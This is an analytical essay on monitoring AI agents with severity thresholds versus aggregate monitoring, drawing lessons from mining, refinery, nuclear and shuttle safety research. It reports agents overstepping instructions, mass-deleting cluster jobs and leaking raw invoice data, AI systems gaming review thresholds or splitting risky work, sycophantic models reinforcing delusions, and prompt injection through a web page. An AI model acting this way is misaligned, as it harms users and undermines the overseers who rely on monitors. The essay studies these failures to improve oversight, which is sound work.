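Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system of this type that blocks actions before they run. A classifier judges each command by its likely real-world effect, whatever its wording. More than twenty rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, weakening security, using code from untrusted sources and skipping a required review. The rules allow some exceptions, but the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. The system also keeps a crude count of lesser events and escalates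 to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

This approach can catch what a narrower measure of severity misses. Anthropic's April pipeline never showed a researcher the two mass deletions of cluster jobs, but auto mode stopped a similar action inside the company. In that case, an agent had tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

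The approach works less well when the danger depends on facts outside the action. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

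Hossain and colleagues describe a harder case. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. To score the potential harm correctly, a monitor has to trace what went into the file, which requires aggregate monitoring, or judging a sequence of actions together. The defenders' fix for such failures therefore already includes much of what their critics ask for.

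Scoring by potential can also overfill the queue, because many ordinary actions could end badly. A large teaching hospital had this problem with its warnings about drug combinations, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Between 2019 and 2021, the software issued 38,409 alerts classed as very severe, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One pair of blood thinners produced about half of the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most overrides were sound. The software's ratings of drug pairs did not take enough account of the patient.

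A company can shorten the queue further by weighting each possible harm by its probability, but reviewers may then miss the total risk from many similar actions. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. Its expected loss is $100, so it passes without review if the threshold is $1,000. If a fleet of agents takes that action a million times a week, the company should expect ten such losses a week, even though the monitor scored every action correctly.

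Scoring by potential therefore answers the objection for events whose danger is visible in a single action. For other events, the difficulty shifts to the scoring, which requires information about the run's history, what the user agreed to, and how often the whole fleet does the same thing.

### Tiers, load limits and planted errors

In practice, this view leads to a system of risk tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person, including actions that nobody thought to list.

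*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a similar division. Automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, new in kind or directed outside the organisation, as well as those in which the system has low confidence. These criteria are broader than a severity score alone, because an action can be new or uncertain without being severe.

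The report also proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each tier. Managers would track how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each and how often they reject one. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the size of the review team helps to set the threshold. It takes money and time, and a company in a hurry to release a model will be tempted to raise the threshold instead.

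Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in their queue and counting how many they catch. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. This method also tests only the reviewers. To test the gate as well, staff have to plant errors before the monitor scores them, and include some that look minor.

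A reviewer who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. Reid and colleagues would give reviewers the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or undo its work. Jarmak adds that every escalation should specify which person decides and what stays paused until that person answers. Otherwise the agent may finish the job while the request waits.

A gate that works well also creates a problem by showing its reviewers only unusual cases. Automation research going back to the 1980s found that operators lose skill and awareness as machines take over routine work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on this research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice their own fatigue. Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people to make, so that reviewers remember what normal activity looks like.

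## The case that serious harm builds up below the threshold

Critics of severity-based review reject the assumption that items with low scores matter little in total, though they can accept that reviewers tire and that most of what agents do is harmless. Many small losses can add up to a large one (addition), parts that are harmless separately can do harm together (combination), and each minor step that people tolerate can make a larger one more likely (escalation).

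### Addition

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown with its search results, illustrate how small harms add up. The start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found that 85% of the answers were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A wrong answer usually wastes a little of one person's time, and a well-designed monitor wouldn't send it to a reviewer. But Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% were wrong, people would receive about 51 million wrong answers an hour.

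The true number is lower because many searches produce no overview, and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cautions that the total is hard to determine. Google says the study has "serious holes". A tenth of the figure would still be about five million wrong answers an hour. Whether that is a serious harm also depends on how much harm the average error does.

The general calculation splits the expected loss at the threshold:

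total expected loss = Σ (pᵢ × cᵢ) for items at or above the threshold + Σ (pᵢ × cᵢ) for items below it

Here pᵢ is the probability that item i causes harm, and cᵢ is the size of that harm. Human review can reduce the first sum, but nobody looks at the items in the second.

Suppose that in one month 20 items score above the review threshold, with an expected loss of 50 units each, and 2 million score below it, with an expected loss of 0.001 units each. The items above the threshold account for 1,000 units and those below it for 2,000, so two thirds of the expected loss comes from items that nobody reviews. If the expected loss per item below the threshold were ten times smaller, those items would account for only 200 units, and most of the expected loss would come from items above the threshold.

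| Average loss per item below the threshold | Total loss below | Total loss above | Share of loss that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |

The argument from addition therefore depends on a very small average loss per item, which companies rarely measure. This average is also hard to measure when losses are uneven. If one item in 10,000 causes a loss of 10 units and the rest cause none, the average is 0.001 units. A reviewer who reads 1,000 items at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

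Even in the first row of the table, having people read the small items one by one would be a mistake. At five minutes each, 2 million items would take more than 80 years of full-time work, and reading each one would save at most 0.001 units on average. Because small harms add up, there is reason to look for causes that many of them share. If half of the small items came from one faulty tool, repairing it would save 1,000 units a month, as much as preventing all 20 severe items.

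*Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise found that, in a population sample with 29 years of follow-up, most dementia cases came from people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did not develop dementia in that time.

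The comparison fits small risks of a serious outcome better than small certain losses, because dementia is severe for everyone who develops it. If a million people each lose a minute, they lose almost two years in total, but few would call that as bad as one person losing two years. Defenders of the severity gate can reasonably refuse to add up such losses.

### Combination

The formula assumes that each item has an expected loss, but sometimes only a set of items has one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of personal details that someone shares with an AI assistant for separate tasks.

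A user in a city of a million people might mention being a nurse while asking about shift patterns, give a birthday for a horoscope some weeks later, and later still ask for advice about twins. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, about 10,000 people fit the first detail. The birthday reduces that to about 27. If one resident in 30 has twins, and the three facts are independent, only about one person fits all three. A monitor that scores each message separately for privacy risk would pass all three, but an assistant that remembers them can identify the user.

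Li and colleagues describe how agreeable replies might combine with other faults. Such replies encourage a user to return and disclose more, and the system could later exploit those disclosures to steer the user's choices. They present this as a mechanism to test and acknowledge that the studies they cite do not establish the whole process.

Most minor items never combine with another item to become dangerous, and finding the exceptions is hard because two million items form about two trillion pairs. A monitor therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for which items to read together, such as those that involve the same user or file, and it will miss dangerous combinations that the rule doesn't cover.

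### Escalation and correction

Research on social media offers some evidence of escalation. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. A moderator could have judged each post acceptable and still missed the change. The study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

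Li and colleagues argue that accumulation depends on the order of events as well as the number of small failures. A request that a user would have refused on the first day may succeed after weeks of trust, and repetition can make an answer seem more credible. A later response can also correct an earlier mistake or weaken a harmful pattern. A simple count would not distinguish an agent that makes ten errors that build on each other from one that makes ten and repairs nine of them within the hour.

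The defenders' case is also stronger if agents or users correct most small errors, because the loss below the threshold is then smaller than the number of errors suggests. A useful running total would have to subtract losses that are later repaired.

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that build up gradually because they focus on vivid disasters and single outputs. A slow loss of independent judgement leaves no obvious record. Such harms are also hard to attribute to an assistant, since a lonely person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. The result can be a standing condition, meaning ongoing low-level harm across many people with no single event to report.

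The cited evidence about people who use chatbots is mixed. In one study, three weeks of repeated interaction with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so the extra use may not have been the cause. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

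### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for gradual harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of a conversation having one of these effects.

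A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: distorting the user's view of reality, taking over moral judgements, and taking over decisions or actions that involve the user's values. Confirming a delusion about a government plot would count as severe reality distortion. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group to protect users' privacy.

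Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as close enough. When the severe rate is under 0.1%, a small number of such errors can change it substantially.

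In most of the study's reality distortion cases, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Some users began with a suspicion that someone was watching them, the AI emphatically agreed, and they built a larger conspiracy on each reply. The other two risks mostly stayed stable. This analysis covered only conversations that reached a moderate or severe level, so it does not show how many mild cases stay mild. A reviewer would need that number to decide whether mild cases deserve attention.

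The upward trend comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Rates also rose within riskier topics, so a shift towards those topics does not fully explain the increase. But the mix of people who send ratings may have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 600 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves those complaints, the same 20 worrying conversations rise from 2% to 2.9% of the total.

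A conversation with the potential for harm does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even when the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. They looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as users who acted on false beliefs or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The researchers expect repeated instances to compound, but could not test this because they examined each conversation in isolation.

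Another result counts against the low-stakes argument, which depends on people noticing and correcting small errors. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. They also favoured conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on user ratings to find such errors would see positive ratings for some of them.

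### Accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. Similarly, each greenhouse gas emission is minor, but together they change the climate.

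Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has damaged public debate, criminals exploit insecure household devices, surveillance has eroded trust and rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot coordinate a response because the public no longer trusts them or agrees on basic facts, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have recovered from the same attack.

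The scenario is a better example of lost resilience than of small events. An attack on three continents' power grids would exceed any severity threshold, although Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them, without any sudden takeover.

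Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports the claim that shocks spread quickly, but the world recovered from much of the disruption, so it is weak evidence for irreversible collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She agrees that the complexity is real and calls for a network of oversight bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

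In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. People organise against technologies that harm them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers bargained over AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so a uniform global decline is unlikely. But Jedlička warns that conflict over AI could itself cause a sudden break.

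This criticism is fair for the 2040 scenario but overstated for Kasirzadeh's theory. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she discusses citizens who resist surveillance, though she expects governments to respond with more surveillance. Past resistance has also had limited effects. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

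In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh connects accumulation to the choice of a threshold. The precautionary principle, roughly, tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator forbids any decision with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each of 1,000 decisions to deploy an AI system adds an independent risk of 0.01%. Every decision passes, but the combined risk exceeds 1% after about 100 decisions and reaches about 9.5% after all 1,000.

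Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that an ideal version of the principle would still work. It would include the "snowball effect" by which this year's development makes next year's more likely and harder to reverse, and at some point the risk would exceed the limit. They agree with Vredenburgh that politicians would struggle to apply it. Their solution requires someone to keep a running total of the risk, which a rule applied to one decision at a time does not require.

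Vredenburgh's example of a financial crisis suggests that counting incidents may not be enough to detect accumulating risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Until reserves became too low, a bank in difficulty could borrow from others, so the weakening system still appeared to cope and its troubles did not prompt stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how banks would withstand a sudden shock. A company that only counted minor AI incidents could miss this kind of weakness, because few might occur.

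### Where the two views part

The dispute is partly about whether small failures predict large ones. If they do, a rise in minor failures is a useful warning even when each one is harmless. If minor and serious failures have different causes, reviewers who study the minor ones will learn little about the serious ones. The argument that small harms add up holds either way, since millions of wrong answers are a loss even if they lead to nothing worse.

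Whether the failures share a cause also matters. Unrelated failures produce a fairly steady total, and no single repair will remove them. Failures with a shared cause are more dangerous because they can all occur at once, but an engineer who finds the cause can stop them all. The critics' case for aggregate monitoring is stronger when shared causes are common.

Critics of review thresholds expect threshold gaming, in which people or AI systems change their behaviour or the scoring so that items fall just below the line. They also worry about risk splitting, which divides one serious activity into parts that each score too low for review. Defenders usually assume that low scores are honest estimates. If gaming or splitting is common, the items just under the threshold may be the ones most worth reading.

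Even if a critic is right on all these points, they still need a method that companies can afford. Sharma and colleagues showed that software can estimate the total across many conversations without people reading them all, but their estimate was rough and covered one product for one week. Li and colleagues would match the effort to the risk, with longer studies for a personal adviser that remembers its users than for a tool with one isolated task. They warn that searching for patterns may require sensitive personal histories, so a safety measure could become surveillance. Aggregate monitoring also produces false alarms, and staff who investigate a harmless trend every week will have less time for the severe items.

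## Do minor incidents predict major accidents? Evidence from safety research

Workplace safety researchers have argued for almost a century about whether small failures predict large ones. The argument began with Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

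Many of them drew two lessons from it. The first was that the ratio is constant, so a site with 600 harmless accidents can expect two major injuries. The second was that accidents of every size have the same causes, so a company that eliminates the small ones will also prevent the large ones. The first lesson is still in use. Arnold Air Force Base's *Too many incidents* includes a graphic stating that 29 minor injuries will occur for every 300 near misses. If both lessons were right, a review threshold based on severity would exclude most of the available information about the next disaster.

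### Problems with Heinrich's ratio

Heinrich's data cannot support either lesson. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares the four editions of his book and finds that its claims changed without explanation. In the first edition, all 330 accidents have the same cause. The second calls them similar instead, and the third adds that they involve the same person. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those accidents would have hurt nobody, and few companies would have kept files on them. The original records are lost, and Manuele doubts that they ever existed in the form Heinrich described.

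The ratio also doesn't hold for particular hazards. If it applied to falls from the tenth floor of a building site, a worker who fell would have a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt. The top of the triangle also covered more than deaths. Heinrich counted an injury as major if anyone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation official, which included almost anything beyond first aid.

National trends are hard to reconcile with a constant ratio of minor injuries to deaths. The American Society of Safety Professionals' article *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that the US rate of nonfatal recordable injuries fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by 25.5%. The Campbell Institute's *Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2022) describes the same gap over nearly thirty years. Both rates fell, however, so a looser relationship remains possible, and some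 of the drop in minor injuries may reflect less reporting.

### Thirteen years of mine records

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's minor events in one year predicted a death there the next. They reported their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each extra event multiplies the odds of a death the following year by 1.10.

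| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

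Large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths, so most of the link between incidents and later deaths disappears once the analysis adjusts for hours worked. After that adjustment, 22,140 events that injured nobody still helped predict future deaths, while almost 150,000 ordinary injuries added no detectable information.

The explanation probably lies in what the regulator makes mines report. Mines must report an event without an injury only if it is on a list of dangerous kinds, such as an unplanned roof fall, a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes or a hoist failure. About three quarters of the reported events without injuries were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, and Yorio and Moore point out that these could easily have killed someone. The regulator's list had therefore already selected the near misses for their potential to cause serious harm.

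The ordinary injuries and the deaths had different main causes. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) used the same records in *Heinrich Revisited* and found that handling materials caused about a third of ordinary injuries but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 6% to 10% of ordinary injuries.

Permanently disabling injuries complicate this account, because they were the strongest predictor of a death even though nearly half of them also came from handling materials. Moore and colleagues conclude that minor events can predict deaths without sharing a cause with them, perhaps because a badly run mine has more of both. They expect a mine that reduces its minor events to reduce its deaths as well, through better habits and leadership. That may be true, but an observational study cannot establish it.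 A manager could also reduce back strains without making the roof any safer.

The study's totals and averages imply roughly 180,000 mine-years (one mine operating for one year), with a death in about one in 270. Twenty extra near misses would multiply the odds of a death by about 1.5, raising the risk from roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. An inspector with a thousand mines to visit could use that difference to decide where to start, but the manager of a single mine could not use it to forecast a death.

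The data also do not show that a fixed number of small events is equivalent to one large event. Yorio and Moore say that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the number is about 25 using their unadjusted figures and about 16 using their adjusted ones.

### Minor injuries that could have killed

Researchers who study serious injuries have tried to identify which minor events deserve attention. In work described by ASSP, seven multinational companies supplied accounts of accidents and near misses, and reviewers judged whether a repeat of each one could realistically kill or seriously injure someone. On average, they judged that 21% of reported cases could, with a range from 10% to 36% between companies.

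Two broken feet can look identical in an injury log even if one worker stepped on a rock in the car park and a forklift ran over the other worker's foot. Only the forklift injury belongs in the 21%. Repairing the car park would improve the company's injury rate without reducing the risk of a death.

The two groups also had different causes. In a sample of 90 cases, failures of life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42% of the cases with serious potential and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to those rules accounted for 11% of the cases with serious potential and 74% of the others. Part of this difference follows from the rules themselves, since companies write them only for dangerous tasks, and an injury like a sprained wrist seldom involves such a task.

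*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same* (2024) reports a more careful comparison of 38 construction accidents, in which experts judged the causes without knowing how badly anyone was hurt. They looked for direct controls, which are safeguards that work even when a worker makes a mistake. These were missing or inadequate in all 13 serious injuries and in one of the 13 minor ones. Again, the selection of cases explains some of the difference. The minor cases all involved less than 500 joules of energy, while the near misses had to involve more than 1,500, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. The near misses also had to lack a direct control, so the selection criteria guaranteed that they would resemble the serious injuries on that point.

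The same paper cites a Dutch study by Bellamy that partly reconciles the two camps. When Bellamy compared accidents involving the same hazard, every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in the nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. Among explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal cases and 13% of the others. Investigators can therefore learn a good deal about fatal explosions from small ones, even if they learn nothing about explosions from unrelated injuries such as strained backs.

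### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's Texas City refinery returned to their trailers from a lunch held to praise the site's record on personal injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reviews the disaster in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). Operators restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, liquid shot out of the stack and the vapour ignited. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed beside the process area for convenience, some as close as 121 feet from the unit.

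About 15 minutes before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control system showed 7.9 feet, according to the CSB's 2007 final report. Counting slips and falls could not have revealed a faulty level reading. Companies in the industry still tended to judge their safety by such counts. The CSB's chair told reporters that BP did too, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

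Minor events at the refinery did point to the explosion. The unit had a long history of releases and fires. Investigators found that most start-ups of the same tower over the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressure or liquid levels, and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. Those start-ups caused no harm, but they closely resembled the one that led to the explosion.

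The oil industry later adopted a standard with four tiers of process-safety indicators. The top two tiers cover actual leaks and releases, and companies report them industry-wide. The lower two are for use inside a plant and cover measures such as how often a safety system was activated. A plant that uses the standard still counts minor events, but of the kinds that can lead to a fire.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores a near miss

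The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and calculates how close each event came to disaster. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That accident had a clear precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at 9% power, someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island with the reactor near full power.

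For a sudden event, such as a loss of outside electricity, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given what had already failed. They start from a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage. They set the failure probability of everything that failed to 1 and leave equipment that worked at its normal failure probability, because it could have failed too.

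Suppose that a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. In this invented example, the second generator has a 3% chance of failing, the backup cooling has a 5% chance, and there is a 20% chance that nobody restores power in time. If only this sequence matters, then

conditional core damage probability = 1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. Analysts would add the results for any other sequences. If the first generator had failed because of contaminated fuel, the second might share the fault and have a 30% chance of failing. The answer would then be 3 in 1,000, although the visible event would be exactly the same.

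Some faults cause no event at all and just leave a plant more vulnerable for a time. For these the analysts calculate an increase in core damage probability:

increase = (yearly core damage frequency with the fault − frequency without it) × years the fault lasted

If a broken pump raises the frequency from 2 to 10 in 100,000 per year and stays broken for six months, the increase in probability is 4 in 100,000.

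An event or fault is a precursor if its result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For sudden events, the lower cut-off can be somewhat higher, depending on the plant, to keep routine shutdowns from filling the list. The programme is therefore a kind of severity gate, but it scores potential harm and records events a thousand times less serious than those it calls significant.

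Davis-Besse is again the best-known case. In March 2002, workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracked fittings and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so the event would score close to zero if rated by the harm it caused.

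The regulator's analysts had to estimate how likely the weakened lid was to give way. They combined this estimate with two other faults at the plant. Debris could have clogged the supply of recirculated cooling water, and it might also have disabled the high-pressure pumps. Over a year, the three faults together raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor.

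The calculation came only after the discovery, though smaller signs had appeared for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the plant's air monitors so quickly that by 2001 staff were changing them every other day instead of every month. On its own, a dirty filter is a maintenance chore that would score far below 1 in a million. It became important once someone asked where the rust was coming from. Even a scoring method this thorough depends on people to connect a minor symptom with the path to an accident that it belongs to.

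### Normalisation of deviance

Even when people notice the right events, normalisation of deviance can lead them to stop worrying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never reach them. In 1981, after the second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and decided that the damage was within a safe margin. When damage recurred on later flights, they treated it as expected, and when it got worse, they revised their expectations. Vaughan argues that nobody broke the rules. Engineers followed the official procedure for accepting a risk, and they used each successful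 flight as evidence for accepting it again.

The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers and managers discussed whether cold made the damage more likely. They looked mainly at the flights with damage, which covered a wide range of temperatures. The presidential commission on the accident later included the undamaged flights and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Grouping the flights by temperature revealed a pattern that the overall count of seven damaged flights in 24 did not show.

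NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had images, and staff treated the damage as routine repair work. In October 2002, a piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA launched twice more without fixing the problem, and Columbia was lost on the second of those flights.

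Normalisation is easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. In the 2024 construction study, experts found that workers had grown too comfortable with a risk in 10 of the 13 serious injuries and 11 of the 13 minor ones. A condition this common cannot identify which site is about to have a fatal accident. Vaughan's account is more useful for explaining why organisations ignore relevant precursors than for finding them.

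### How near misses change people's decisions

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this mechanism in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a fault, and the craft survived only because the sun was in a lucky position. In a third, the sun was in an unlucky position and the craft was destroyed. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but people rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the unlucky one.

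In another experiment, people controlling a Mars rover chose whether to drive on or wait when a dust storm threatened. Everyone received the same probability that a storm would wreck the rover. Those who also knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive. They had no reason to think the rover was stronger, but the same probability apparently felt less dangerous to them.

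Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect can reverse. People who learned that a house had come through past storms undamaged were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one, but they became more cautious when the description stressed how close the damage had come. Participants in these studies made decisions about imaginary rovers and houses, with no one's job or life at stake. Even so, the results suggest that the wording of a near-miss report affects what its readers do, such as whether the same event is described as "no harm occurred" or "one defence was left".

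### Raw counts and shared causal paths

Most of this evidence can be reconciled by dividing minor events into two kinds. Some, such as roof falls, abnormal start-ups and eroded O-rings, share a causal path with a disaster, meaning that the same hazard and the same failed defences could lead to a serious accident. Others could not have become serious, and even a very large number of them would do little to help predict a disaster.

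A raw count mixes the two kinds. It can still weakly indicate how well an organisation is run, which may be why disabling injuries predicted deaths in the mines. But the total can fall while the dangerous events become more common. Similarly, the overall rate of unauthorised messages in OpenAI's training run stayed flat while the severe ones increased.

This evidence partly supports critics of severity gates. Minor events can help predict major accidents, and a gate that scores events by the harm they caused will discard the useful ones with the rest. But researchers found the best predictors by selecting events for their potential to cause serious harm, as defenders of the gates recommend. This approach is difficult because someone has to know the causal paths to major accidents beforehand.

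### What carries over to AI

Some of the older debate recurs in the literature on AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw lessons from nine industries and recommend collecting reports of near misses. They cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and add that reducing near misses can reduce harm. The estimate's resemblance to Heinrich's number is not further evidence for it. Yorio and Moore cite another healthcare study, on medication errors, that found no evidence of a fixed ratio. Evidence from mines and refineries suggests that the benefit of reducing near misses also depends on which ones a company reduces.

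Identifying which minor incidents predict major accidents is harder for AI because the causes of AI failures are poorly understood. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. One incident can involve all three. For example, when an agent sends private data to a stranger, a web page may have carried a hidden instruction, the software may have failed to filter it, and the agent may have mistaken it for the user's request.

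Even developers can struggle to trace the cause of a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. Nobody has a diagram of how changes to a model's training affect one another, like the ones reactor analysts use to see how one pump's failure affects another pump.

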